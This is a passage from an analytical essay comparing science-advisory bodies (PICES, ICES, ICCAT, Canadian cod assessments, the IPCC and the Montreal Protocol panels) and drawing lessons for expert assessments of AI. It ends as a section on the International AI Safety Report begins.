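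### Meetings, money and data after 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested both marine science organisations. Several ICES members told their scientists to boycott or avoid activities that Russians attended, and the ICES council then suspended all Russian delegates, members and experts (Baird Maritime, *Russia temporarily suspended from ICES activities*). Russia said the ban would hamper the council's research (Saving Seafood (2022)).

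Russia kept its seat at PICES. The *2023 Governing Council Report and Decisions* (2023) lists all six members as represented in Seattle that October, and all six had delegates at nine further council meetings up to May 2026. The 2025 annual meeting in Yokohama drew 693 participants from 26 countries, the second-largest attendance in the organisation's history, according to PICES's *2025 December Intersessional Governing Council Meeting Report and Decisions* (2025).

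The provisional programme for the 2026 meeting gives some indication of who worked with whom, which the total does not. It lists the scientists due to run each of 24 sessions and workshops. Seven had both American and Chinese organisers. Russians were due to help run only two, one on long-term ocean observations and one on small fish and other prey in the open ocean, both alongside Americans. Russia was still taking part, but its scientists had a small share in organising the work.

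Russia was also late paying its membership fees. Each member pays the same annual fee, C$165,100 for 2026, and a country that misses two years is in default. In November 2024 all six members accepted a compromise under which Russia could keep speaking and voting, but only members not in default would count when a decision needed consensus. Russia paid its 2023 fee soon afterwards and then fell behind again, so the council renewed the arrangement a year later. By May 2026 Russia had paid its 2024 fee and was out of default, but it still owed the fee for 2025.

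PICES (2025) gives two budgets for 2026, one of C$1,121,000 and an austerity version of C$1,054,000. After planned transfers from reserves, the first needs fees from all six members and the second from only five. PICES had in effect found a way to operate without Russian money while keeping Russian delegates. The arrears do not look like a protest, because Russia said it intended to pay once the situation allowed, and NASCO (2026) notes that it was also behind with its 2024 and 2025 dues to the North Atlantic salmon organisation.

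There is less evidence about data exchange. PICES used to keep a collection of its data on a server at TINRO, a Russian fisheries institute. By May 2026 the whole collection was on Zenodo, a public online repository, which the council described as a secure way to keep the data accessible. The old data remained available to everyone, but this does not show that members share as much new data as they did before 2022. Visas and permits also caused problems. Work-permit applications for Chinese interns at the secretariat in Canada were cancelled after a long wait with no reply.

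### Does a narrow mandate keep rivals at the table?

One possible reason rival governments work together in PICES is that it requires so little of them. Its findings do not reduce anyone's catch, so a government gives up nothing by agreeing with them, and its scientists can share data without giving rivals an argument for cutting its quota. Delegates can also defend their attendance to critics at home as purely scientific. Most people interviewed for the review thought inclusion, cooperation and trust were essential to PICES, and the review describes it as an "apolitical and safe environment".

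Geography could explain why ICES suspended Russians and PICES did not, equally as well as the difference in their mandates. ICES gives catch advice, but it suspended Russians from its research as well as its advisory work. It did so because of a war in Europe, where most of its members are. PICES has no European members apart from Russia.

Bodies with more power in the same ocean are a better comparison, and the same rival countries have stayed in them. All six PICES members attended the scientific meetings of the North Pacific Fisheries Commission in December 2025, according to VNIRO (2025), the Russian fisheries institute. The commission had already adopted its rule for saury. All the PICES members except China also belong to the North Pacific's salmon commission, which in May 2026 chose a Russian official to succeed an American as its president (VNIRO, 2026). In the Atlantic, Russia still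 takes part in votes on mackerel limits, though it votes against them.

A narrow mandate is therefore not necessary to keep rivals attending. A body that sets limits gives governments a different reason to attend, because a country that stays away loses its say over its own catch. The evidence fits a weaker claim, that the narrow mandate may have made PICES easier to join and cheaper to stay in. But attendance is less impressive when a seat costs each government only C$165,100 a year and Russia kept its seat while it was behind with the fee.

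The members do not seem attached to the organization's narrow role when they speak about it. At the November 2025 council meeting, China's delegate said that governments should play a larger part in "policy guidance", Russia's delegate repeated the reviewers' call for practical recommendations, and the American delegate promised to collect the views of management agencies. These statements are only weak evidence, because none of the members had yet had to accept a finding that would cost its own fleet money.

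The other reading is that PICES can point to few policy changes because no decision depends on its work. On the scale of take-up, the American request on regime shifts reached at least the first step, and the salmon inquiry reached the second by using PICES's work as evidence. Hofmann and colleagues describe no law, quota or binding standard that came from a PICES finding, but neither they nor anyone else was looking for one systematically. Until November 2025, the council had not asked its executive secretary to find ways of recording when policymakers use PICES science. Six months later she reported that past uses were hard to reconstruct, and council members discussed giving the search to a master's student.

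This gap in the record is partly due to the kind of science PICES does. Researchers can measure how far ministers exceed ICES advice because ICES publishes a figure in tonnes every year. They can't do the same for a plankton model or a manual on measuring carbon dioxide, even if fisheries managers rely on both. PICES probably has some influence through the fisheries commission, which has a cooperation agreement with it and has put representatives on a PICES working group. But it was the commission that turned science into a rule, when it had to make a decision about saury.

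The evidence so far favors the second reading, at least as a description of PICES's record. Thirty years of joint research have built trust and common methods among governments that agree on little else, but almost nobody can say what those governments did differently as a result. An AI panel with a similarly narrow mandate could avoid part of this problem by recording, from its first report onward, who uses each finding and for what.

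The new mission statement commits PICES to providing information that will "inform decisions and actions", so the first reading may still get a proper test. That would happen when a PICES forecast gives one member grounds to demand that another fish less.

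## Atlantic bluefin tuna and northern cod: advice overruled, and advice that was wrong

Unlike ICES and PICES, the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) can set catch limits that bind all its member governments, except any that formally object. ICCAT both assesses the stocks and regulates fishing. Researchers from the member countries, meeting as its Standing Committee on Research and Statistics, estimate the stocks and advise on catches, and government delegates then set the limits.

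ICCAT manages bluefin tuna as two stocks. The western stock spawns mainly in the Gulf of Mexico, and boats from the United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico fish it. The eastern stock is much larger and spawns in the Mediterranean. The European Union held 56% of the eastern quota for 2010, far ahead of Morocco, Japan and Tunisia.

### Twice the advised catch

In the mid-2000s the eastern catch limit was 32,000 tonnes a year, but scientists estimated that boats were catching 50,000 tonnes or more. In 2006 the committee warned that the stock might soon collapse, and its advice implied a catch of about 15,000 tonnes. ICCAT (2006) repeated the warning in the preamble to a 15-year recovery plan, then set a limit of 29,500 tonnes for 2007, falling to 25,500 by 2010. The European Commission had proposed these figures, while the United States had argued for 15,000. On the scale of take-up, this counts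 as advice that the delegates cited but did not write into the rule.

| Fishing year | Scientists' advice when delegates set the limit (tonnes) | Limit (tonnes) | Limit above the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | about 15,000 | 29,500 | 97% |
| 2008 | about 15,000 | 28,500 | 90% |
| 2009 | 8,500 to 15,000 | 22,000 | at least 47% |
| 2010, as revised in 2008 | 8,500 to 15,000 | 19,950 | at least 33% |
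| 2010, as revised again in 2009 | below 15,000 | 13,500 | none |

At the same 2006 meeting, delegates followed the advice on the western stock. The committee had calculated that this stock would grow under a steady catch of 2,100 tonnes, and delegates adopted that figure as the limit in a second decision (ICCAT, 2006). This lowered the limit by only about a fifth, and American boats had been catching far less than their quota. In the east, the advice meant halving the limit and cutting the real catch by about 70%. In EU waters, ministers also followed ICES most closely when it proposed small changes.

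Three outside reviewers commissioned by ICCAT reported in 2008 that many people regarded the management of eastern bluefin as an international disgrace. They mainly blamed members that broke the rules and failed to report their catches. They also proposed suspending the fishery, as the campaign group Tag A Giant (2008) noted.

Delegates met in Marrakech that November and rejected a suspension. ICCAT (2008) set limits of 22,000 tonnes for 2009 and 19,950 for 2010. The EU presented this as a 30% cut over two years (EUbusiness), while IUCN, the international conservation union, complained that the new quota was almost 50% above the recommended level. Both figures are correct, because the previous limit was nearly twice the recommended level.

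### The threat of a trade ban

CITES, the endangered-species convention, can ban international commercial trade in a species by listing it in Appendix I. Japan bought most of the Atlantic bluefin catch, so a listing would have closed the main market.

Delegates in Marrakech were already worried about this. Tag A Giant reported that Japan and several other countries warned that, without firm action, control of bluefin would pass to CITES. Canadian officials told Taiwan's delegation that CITES would judge the species as a whole, so countries fishing the western stock would suffer for overfishing in the east. A footnote in ICCAT's 2008 decision also let delegates revise the 2010 limit in response to "relevant international developments". The footnote does not name CITES, but delegates very likely had it in mind.

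A July 2009 draft of the *Thunnus thynnus Appendix I listing proposal* (2009) accused ICCAT of consistently setting quotas above the scientific advice. Monaco formally proposed the listing that autumn, and ICCAT's scientists met in October to compare the stock with the CITES criteria. In November ICCAT (2009) cut the 2010 catch limit from 19,950 to 13,500 tonnes. It also committed to suspending the fishery in 2011 if its scientists found a serious threat of collapse.

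ICCAT's chairman, Fabio Hazin, called the new limit "in full conformity with the scientific advice", in a Reuters report that INFOSAMAK reproduced. The tonnage did conform, but in 2008 the committee had also advised a ban on fishing from May to July, when the tuna spawn, and the new plan still let purse seiners (boats that encircle whole schools with a net) fish from 15 May to 15 June. Campaigners kept calling for a trade ban, according to The Independent's *Greens urge tuna ban*.

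In March 2010 the CITES parties rejected Monaco's proposal by 68 votes to 20, with 30 abstentions, after Japan had lobbied hard against it. Eight months later ICCAT lowered the catch limit to 12,900 tonnes for 2011.

### Why the limits fell and the tuna came back

The upper end of the scientific advice was about 15,000 tonnes in 2006, 2008 and 2009, so the 2009 cut moved the limit to the existing advice and is not explained by better science. The European Commission (2009) said the new plans brought fishing into line with "the latest scientific opinions", but the tonnage in those opinions was much the same as the tonnage its own proposal had exceeded three years earlier.

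The threat of a ban fits the timing better. The 2006 plan had set a limit of 25,500 tonnes for 2010. Delegates cut it by 22% in 2008 and by a further 32% in 2009. Between those two cuts, the threat of a listing became a formal proposal with a date for the vote. This is fairly strong evidence, though not proof, because ICCAT was under other pressure too. The reviewers had embarrassed it, and it had just begun a review of each member's compliance, with penalties. The limits also stayed down after the vote failed, perhaps because delegates expected the proposal to return at the next CITES meeting or because a higher limit had become hard to defend.

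A listing would have reduced what each government could gain by holding out for a larger share of the catch. In the mackerel dispute, a government that held out could still sell its fish, at least to customers who did not ask for a sustainability certificate. Under a trade ban, a government that won a larger share of the tuna could not have sold it to Japan. A penalty from outside the advisory body can therefore strengthen the effect of its advice, at least when the penalty falls on every party and none of them can veto it. The advice also supported the penalty in this case, because Monaco relied on estimates by ICCAT's own scientists.

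Once the catch limit was lowered, enforcement helped bring the actual catch down. The 2006 plan let purse seiners fish for six months of the year, the 2008 decision for two and the 2009 decision for one. Each country had to remove a quarter of its fleet's excess capacity by 2010 and the rest by 2013. The EU had to give up 4,020 tonnes of later quotas to make up for overfishing in 2007. Checks on this fishery are still detailed. In 2026 delegates asked Albania to state each large vessel's quota, and one asked why the country's tuna farms could hold more fish than its quota allowed, according to ICCAT (2026).

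Good breeding years probably explain part of the recovery, though not why governments cut the limits. Scientists later found that unusually many tuna had hatched in 2003, before the recovery plan existed. The plan then set a minimum catch size of 30 kilograms, with exceptions, which gave more of these fish time to spawn. Otherwise, a fleet that could catch 50,000 tonnes a year might have taken many of them before they spawned. Nobody has separated the effect of the lower catches from that of the good breeding years, and the two probably reinforced each other.

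In 2009 scientists thought a recovered stock might one day support catches of around 50,000 tonnes a year. ICCAT (2025) set the annual eastern limit for 2026 to 2028 at 48,403 tonnes, more than three and a half times the limit for 2010. World Fishing's *ICCAT boosts EU bluefin tuna quota* (2025) reports that the EU's fisheries commissioner, Costas Kadis, linked the recovery to the plan introduced in 2007. But that plan's first limits were almost double what scientists had advised, so the 2009 revision deserves more of the credit.

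### Setting the limit by formula

In 2022 ICCAT adopted a management procedure for bluefin, meant to replace bargaining over the total catch. It goes further than ICES's harvest control rule because delegates agree in advance which data to use and how to combine them, as well as the final formula. One Angler's Voyage (2025), an American fishing blog, explains that scientists take a weighted average of several measures of abundance in each area, and that the limit is a fixed share of the result. Before ICCAT adopted the procedure, scientists tested candidates on simulated tuna populations, aiming for at least a 60% chance that the real stock would be neither depleted nor fished too hard.

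Such procedures have not ended long debates, although SeafoodSource's *ICCAT adopts skipjack management procedure, increases Atlantic bluefin TAC* describes them as a way to avoid long debates when a stock is in trouble. In November 2025 the formula gave 2,568 tonnes for the western stock, about 6% less than the limit then in force. After what ICCAT called "long and intense discussions", delegates set 3,081.6 tonnes, 13% more than the old limit.

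Under ICCAT's rules, a total catch of up to 120% of the formula's figure does not count as an exceptional circumstance, the kind of event that would call the procedure into question. The preamble to the new western limit (ICCAT, 2025) cites this allowance, and the limit of 3,081.6 tonnes is exactly 120% of the formula's 2,568. ICCAT had used an allowance for catches that overshoot to set the limit itself. Its press release still described the new limits as based on the procedure.

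The higher limit left no room for catches above it. The United States then told ICCAT that it would count only commercial catches against its western quota and report recreational catches separately. The EU objected that the formula covers all tuna killed, whoever catches them. If the commercial boats fill the quota, the recreational catch will push the total past the 120% mark.

A formula agreed in advance makes this kind of departure easy to measure, since anyone can compare 3,081.6 with 2,568, but it does not stop governments from departing.

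### How scientists overestimated the northern cod

ICCAT's delegates overruled scientific advice about bluefin tuna, and later events supported that advice. For about a decade after 1977, Canadian ministers broadly followed scientists' advice on northern cod, the stock off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, but the advice was wrong.

Foreign trawlers drove catches of northern cod to a peak of about 810,000 tonnes in 1968. When Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles in 1977, it set a target of catching less than a fifth of the fishable cod each year, which most experts considered cautious. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), an international body, continued to assess the stock for most of the next ten years.

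The scientists estimated cod numbers by working backwards from the catch. Once all the cod that hatched in a given year are dead, they can add up how many boats landed at each age, allow for natural deaths and work out how many were alive in any earlier year. Managers need to know about the fish that are still in the sea, but the method works poorly for those because boats have not yet caught most of them.

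For recent years the scientists therefore needed another indicator of abundance, and they had two. One was a survey in which research ships trawled at chosen stations every autumn, but the series was short and its results varied widely from year to year. The other was the offshore fishing fleet's catch rate (tonnes of cod caught per hour of trawling), which varied less.

A catch rate follows the size of a stock closely only if boats search more or less at random, and skippers do nothing of the kind. Cod gather in dense shoals. As the stock shrank, the remaining fish still gathered, and trawlers with good sonar found the shoals and filled their nets almost as fast as before. Better gear and experience raised the catch rate further. Fisheries scientists often write the relationship as:

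catch rate = q × (stock size)^b

Here q stands for the efficiency of the fleet and b for how closely the catch rate follows the stock. If b is 1, halving the stock halves the catch rate. But if b is 0.3, losing 80% of the stock lowers the catch rate by only 38%, and a 60% increase in fleet efficiency offsets almost all of that fall. These values are only illustrative, but they show how accurate catch reports can mislead.

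The error can also speed up the decline. If the true stock is 500,000 tonnes and scientists believe it is a million, a catch limit meant to be 17% of the stock is actually 34%. The stock falls, but the catch rate hardly moves, so the next estimate is also too high.

In *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*, Walters and Maguire (1996) warn that scientists who use commercial catch rates as an index of abundance run a major risk of overestimating the stock, and they urge continued investment in surveys. They add that optimistic long-term forecasts also did damage by encouraging the industry to build too large a fleet. Maguire was later one of ICCAT's three outside reviewers.

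Inshore fishermen reported falling catches, which may have reflected the stock better because their gear was fixed in place and could not follow the shoals. In 1986 their association paid for a critique by biologists at Memorial University in Newfoundland, who argued that the official estimates were too high. The critique had little effect at the time.

### The correction, and what ministers did with it

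Early in 1989 government scientists concluded that the northern cod stock was far smaller than they had thought, and that boats had been fishing it at about twice the target rate or more. Fishing at the target rate would allow a catch of about 125,000 tonnes, less than half the 1988 limit. The fisheries minister, Tom Siddon, set the limit at 235,000 tonnes.

| Year | Limit (tonnes) | Circumstances |
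|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 266,000 | Set before the revision |
| 1989 | 235,000 | 88% above the catch at the target rate |
| 1990 | just under 200,000 | An independent panel under Leslie Harris delivers its final report |
| 1991 | 190,000 | |
| 1992 | 185,000, cut to 120,000 in February | The government closes the fishery on 2 July |

The closure put 30,000 people out of work, according to Owens's *Take the Long View*. Canada reopened a small inshore fishery in the late 1990s, closed it again in 2003 and formally ended the moratorium only in 2024. According to the Council of the EU, NAFO still kept its recovery measures in place when it adopted a catch limit for the year starting in July 2025.

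Chisholm, a student at Memorial University, says the Harris panel (officially the Northern Cod Review Panel) put the blame squarely on weak science. She argues instead that politicians misused that science to justify building up the industry. The dates are consistent with some of each explanation. Until 1988 the limits were based on a bad estimate. From 1989 ministers had a better one and still allowed nearly twice the catch that the target rate implied, almost the same excess as ICCAT allowed for bluefin in 2007. A correct assessment in 1985 would have helped only if ministers had been more willing to act on it than they were in 1989.

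Scientists still argue about how far fishing alone explains the collapse. Some blamed a shortage of young fish, but Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse*, found no sign of such a shortage in six collapsed Canadian cod stocks, and calculated that they would almost certainly have detected a fall of 20%. However, offshore survey results kept dropping after the fishery closed, which is difficult to blame on fishing. Test boats close to shore recorded catch rates above normal commercial levels during the same period, so even then a high catch rate was a poor guide to the state of the whole stock.

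The role of catch rates is also open to dispute. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod?*, a later study, notes that some who draw this lesson have not checked it against the data, and re-estimates the stock to test it. The scientists certainly overestimated the stock, but it is less certain how much smaller the error would have been if they had relied on their noisy surveys alone.

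Even so, the episode shows that an assessment can be wrong when government scientists, international reviewers and the large fishing companies all accept it. Their agreement was only weak evidence that the estimate was right, because they largely relied on the same data. Peer reviewers can find mistakes in calculations, but they cannot easily find errors in data that only the industry collects. The people who doubted the estimate had separate evidence from the catch in their own traps. Reviewers of AI systems face the same difficulty when most of the test data come from developers.

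ICCAT's bluefin procedure still uses some catch rates, from Japanese longliners and from tuna traps in Morocco and Portugal, but combines them with counts of tuna larvae and sightings from aircraft. According to ICCAT, its scientific committee plans to reassess the stocks in 2026 or 2027 and wants to finish the first review of the whole procedure by 2028. Those checks should show whether these measures of abundance still follow the number of tuna in the sea.

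## The climate and ozone panels: two ways of tying science to governments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments far more say over the wording of its findings than the fisheries bodies do. Its 195 member governments order a new set of reports every five to seven years, and unpaid scientists write them from published research. Delegates then negotiate the summaries line by line. The three expert panels that serve the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, publish their conclusions without this step. But the treaty gives governments a quick way to turn those conclusions into binding limits, which climate negotiators lack.

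### From outline to approved summary

Three working groups each write a main report: one on the physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on ways to limit emissions. A synthesis report then combines them. Under the rules in IPCC (2013), experts and officials first draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and governments then decide whether to go ahead and on what schedule and budget. Governments already argue about wording at this stage. De Pryck notes in *Governmental Approval* that some have opposed even the term "fossil fuel" in an outline, partly because oil producers wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of warming.

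Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors. Each working group's bureau, a committee that governments elect, chooses from the nominees and can add experts whom nobody nominated. It must aim for a range of scientific views and a mix of regions, and an author team should normally include at least two people from developing countries.

The drafts go through three rounds of review. Experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments on the second. Governments then send written comments on the final draft of the summary (IPCC, 2024). The authors reply to the comments in writing, and the panel later publishes the drafts, comments and replies. For the 2021 report on physical science, 234 authors dealt with 78,007 comments.

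Delegates usually take a week to approve the summary for policymakers, the only part of the report that most people read. The authors sit on a podium while delegates go through the text. If a few delegations object to a sentence, they discuss it with the authors in a huddle at the back of the room. If many object, the chair sets up a contact group led by two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes once nobody objects. If objections remain, the panel can delete the sentence or record the disagreement, for example in a footnote.

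The authors have some power here too, because the panel would face severe criticism if it changed a statement without their consent. De Pryck recounts the experience of John Broome, a philosopher who worked on the 2014 synthesis report. Governments were close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice when its authors threatened to resign, and the two sides compromised the next day.

Delegates accept each report as a whole, without negotiating the long chapters behind the summary. Acceptance means they regard the report as comprehensive, objective and balanced. According to IPCC (2024), authors can then make only minor edits and any changes needed to keep the chapters consistent with the summary.

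### The scale of confidence and likelihood

The rules tell authors to use fixed terms for uncertainty, so that "likely" means the same in a chapter on rainfall as in one on glaciers. Authors judge how strong the evidence is and how far it agrees, and from these they assign a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they also use a likelihood scale:

| Term | Probability |
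|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Readers can use the scale to follow a judgement over time. In 2001 the panel called it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. The equivalent finding was "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. By 2021 the panel called human influence on warming unequivocal and no longer gave a probability for it.

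Readers do not always understand the climate panel's likelihood terms as intended. When the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues (2009) showed people sentences from the panel's 2007 reports, most took "very likely" to mean well under the intended minimum of 90%. Their estimates were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence also gave the number.

### What approval buys and what it costs

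A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it later. De Pryck reports that governments are generally expected not to reopen approved findings in other international talks, above all the UN climate negotiations. Campaigners also cite the summaries as evidence in court, where approval makes it harder for a government to dismiss them as the opinion of activists. The panel's findings contributed to the 2015 Paris Agreement's goal of trying to limit warming to 1.5°C. This is the third step on the scale of take-up, though the agreement leaves each country to set its own emissions target.

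Approving a report does not commit a government to act. When governments approved the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States asked for the minutes to note that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the next climate summit, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a text "welcoming" the report. None of this changed the approved summary, so other governments could still cite it.

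The climate panel's process is slow. Its sixth assessment cycle began in October 2015 and ended with the synthesis report in March 2023, although the pandemic caused part of the delay. The UN's new AI panel has to report every year and is more independent of governments, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

Governments also press for changes that suit them. The meeting to approve the 2023 synthesis report ran two days over. China tried to remove the figures for how fast emissions must fall to keep warming to 1.5°C from the text, but accepted them in a chart, according to Quartz. Saudi Arabia resisted a Finnish proposal to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change.

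Delegates sometimes remove material from a summary altogether. Carbon Brief's *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* recounts that in 2014 they could not agree on how the summary on limiting emissions should present emissions from countries grouped by income, and with time short they took the material out. A treaty was due the next year, and the figures could have affected how much each group had to cut. Some authors complained that the document had become a summary by policymakers rather than for them. De Pryck notes that most government comments make the text clearer, and that researchers have suggested making the chapters and technical summaries more prominent, which governments are less likely to have toned down.

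### Whether consensus understates the danger

Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026), a news agency report, claims that many of the panel's predictions came true faster than expected. The best-known academic version of this criticism is *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), by Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer. It reviews comparisons of past projections with outcomes and concludes that the panel had underestimated several important changes. It attributes this to scientists valuing restraint and fearing a false alarm more than a missed danger.

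Sea level is the clearest case. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012) found that the sea rose by 3.2 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2011, against the panel's best estimate of 2.0. In 2007 the panel projected a further rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range excluded any future speeding up of ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the panel thought the published research gave no basis for a figure. The summary stated this, but a planner who missed the caveat could easily have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case.

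There are good replies to this criticism. Rahmstorf and his co-authors found that warming itself had closely matched the projections. The panel has also erred in the other direction. In 1990 it projected about 0.3°C of warming a decade, which proved too high, and in 2007 it wrongly stated in its report on impacts that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) checked 17 projections from climate models published since 1970 and found that 14 were consistent with the observed warming after accounting for differences between assumed and actual emissions.

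The critics have therefore shown that the panel understated changes in ice and sea level, but not that its work as a whole understates risk. It is also unclear how much government approval contributes to the understatement. The 2007 report's authors left out the faster ice flow before delegates saw the text, though De Pryck notes that authors sometimes censor themselves because they expect objections. In 2021 governments approved a summary stating that a sea level rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions (low confidence) could not be ruled out. A consensus text can therefore include a severe outcome that experts cannot put a probability on. The panel had no settled way to do this in 2007, and it left the faster ice flow out of its range because the experts did not agree.

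### The dispute over the next reports

Since governments also set the timetable by consensus, a few of them can delay the reports. In the first six cycles, governments agreed on a schedule within two years, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. The seventh cycle began in July 2023 and still had no dates for its three main reports in December 2026.

The argument is about the global stocktake, the review of progress that countries carry out every five years under the Paris Agreement. The next one ends at the climate summit in November 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports ready by then. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya want more time. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates reduced seven proposals to four, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists:

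| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Limiting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The date of the physical science report is hardly in dispute. Saudi Arabia, India and Russia favour the dates in option 3, which would move the other two reports into 2029, nine or ten months later than in option 1. Even under the faster options, only the physical science report would be ready before the technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028.

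The case for delay is partly about fairness. Kenya's representative, Joyce Kimutai, argues that a very fast process would not be inclusive, because scientists in poorer countries struggle to publish in time and to take leave for unpaid work (*Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body*, 2026). Others suspect that countries dependent on fossil fuels are stalling. Ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island countries wrote of "entrenched interests" (ETV Bharat, *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports*, 2026). Russia's economy ministry replied that tying the reports to UN negotiations would threaten the panel's independence. De Pryck told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction, but that some of the points about inclusion were legitimate. The same government can obstruct and raise legitimate points, which makes bad faith hard to prove.

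The panel nearly began 2027 without authority to spend money. The United States, its biggest funder, had left in January 2026, and the Addis Ababa meeting ended without a budget for the following year. Governments agreed one online on 4 December but postponed talks on the timetable for the seventh assessment report (AR7) until a meeting in Singapore in March. The panel announced that all its planned work could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called this "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would go on under very difficult conditions (Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026)).

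In Cash and colleagues' framework, this dispute is about relevance, because the governments that want more time do not need to challenge the report's findings if it comes out after the summit.

### How the ozone treaty uses its panels

The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Article 6 requires the countries that have joined, its parties, to assess the treaty's controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene expert panels beforehand. There are now three:

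- The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the state of the ozone layer and the chemicals in the atmosphere.
- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers what extra ultraviolet light does to people, crops and ecosystems.
- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel covers which uses can switch to a substitute, how soon and at what cost. Its members and committees include engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals.

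Article 2 lets the parties tighten the limits based on these assessments, through a procedure called adjustment. The treaty secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before a meeting. If the parties try and fail to reach consensus, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The decision binds every party and normally takes effect six months after formal notice. National parliaments do not have to ratify it, and unlike members of the tuna commission, parties cannot opt out by objecting.

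Adjustment works only for chemicals that the treaty already controls. To add a new one, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

### The CFC limits of 1990

The 1987 treaty required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs from the 1986 level by 1998. Its negotiators agreed to this before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

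The first scientific assessment, in 1989, concluded that chlorine and bromine from man-made chemicals were mainly responsible for the ozone hole. It also showed that the treaty, which required a 50% cut in CFCs, was too weak. The atmosphere then held about 3 parts per billion of chlorine, and the hole would not close until that fell to between 1.5 and 2 parts per billion. Even if every country complied, chlorine would at least double over the following century. The technology experts reported in the same year that countries could cut CFCs by at least 95% by 2000.

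In June 1990 the parties met in London and replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. Two years later in Copenhagen, after evidence that ozone was also thinning over populated latitudes, they moved the date to 1996. The table shows how much CFC developed countries could use under each version, apart from a few exemptions. Developing countries had later deadlines.

| Year | 1987 treaty | 1990 adjustment | 1992 adjustment |
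|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% of 1986 level | 80% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | none |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | none |
| 2000 | 50% | none | none |

The London adjustment took effect in March 1991, less than nine months after the meeting. At the same meeting, the parties agreed an amendment to control two more chlorine chemicals. It did not take effect until August 1992, and at first it applied only to countries that had ratified it.

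Countries have since phased out almost all the ozone-destroying chemicals that the treaty controls, so this advice reached the fourth step on the scale of take-up. Scientists can also check compliance without asking the producers, since air samples show how much of each chemical is in the atmosphere. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, though declared production was close to zero. Another team traced about half the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell.

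### Was ozone simply an easier problem?

The ozone panels' reports have led to binding law more directly than the climate panel's have, although governments do not approve the ozone reports line by line. Under the ozone treaty, a government that dislikes a finding can oppose the proposal that follows from it, so it has less reason to dispute the report's wording. The UN climate talks have no comparable procedure. The parties to the climate convention never agreed on a general voting rule, so they decide by consensus, and under the Paris Agreement no majority can tighten another country's target. The climate panel's summary is therefore one of the few texts that all governments must agree on, so they have more reason to bargain over it.

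A sceptic would answer that the ozone procedure worked because the problem was easier than climate change. Fairly few companies made CFCs, and many of them could sell the replacements. DuPont, the largest, told US senators in early March 1988 that the evidence did not justify stopping production. Later that month, after a panel of scientists reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere too, DuPont announced that it would stop. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supply most of the world's energy, and several governments depend on selling them.

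This is largely right, but not all substitutes were available in 1987. Electronics firms used a CFC to clean circuit boards and had no agreed alternative. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson argues that the technology panel helped to create the options it assessed. Companies that faced a phase-out sent engineers because they needed solutions, and the engineers brought knowledge that officials could not have got elsewhere. The companies also had interests to protect, but one with a substitute to sell had good reason to challenge a competitor who claimed that none would work. Such challenges are a better safeguard against bias than a declaration of interests alone.

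Methyl bromide, a pesticide controlled by the same treaty, offers a rough test of the two explanations. The panels and the procedure were the same, but some farmers had no substitute they considered adequate. Developed countries were due to stop most uses by 2005, but the parties allowed the United States exemptions that year of more than a third of its 1991 level, largely for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. American exemptions continued for about another decade. The shortage of accepted substitutes slowed the phase-out considerably but did not stop it.

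The availability of substitutes therefore probably explains most of the difference between the ozone and climate results. The procedure explains the narrower matter of how a 1989 finding could become a binding limit by early 1991. In 2016 governments extended the treaty to a cause of climate change, amending it to phase down hydrofluorocarbons. These refrigerants do almost no harm to the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and industry already had some replacements for them.

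## The International AI Safety Report: an expert assessment that governments advise on but do not approve

The International AI Safety Report has much the same purpose as the climate panel's reports, but delegates do not negotiate its summary. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, and an independent chair decides what goes in.

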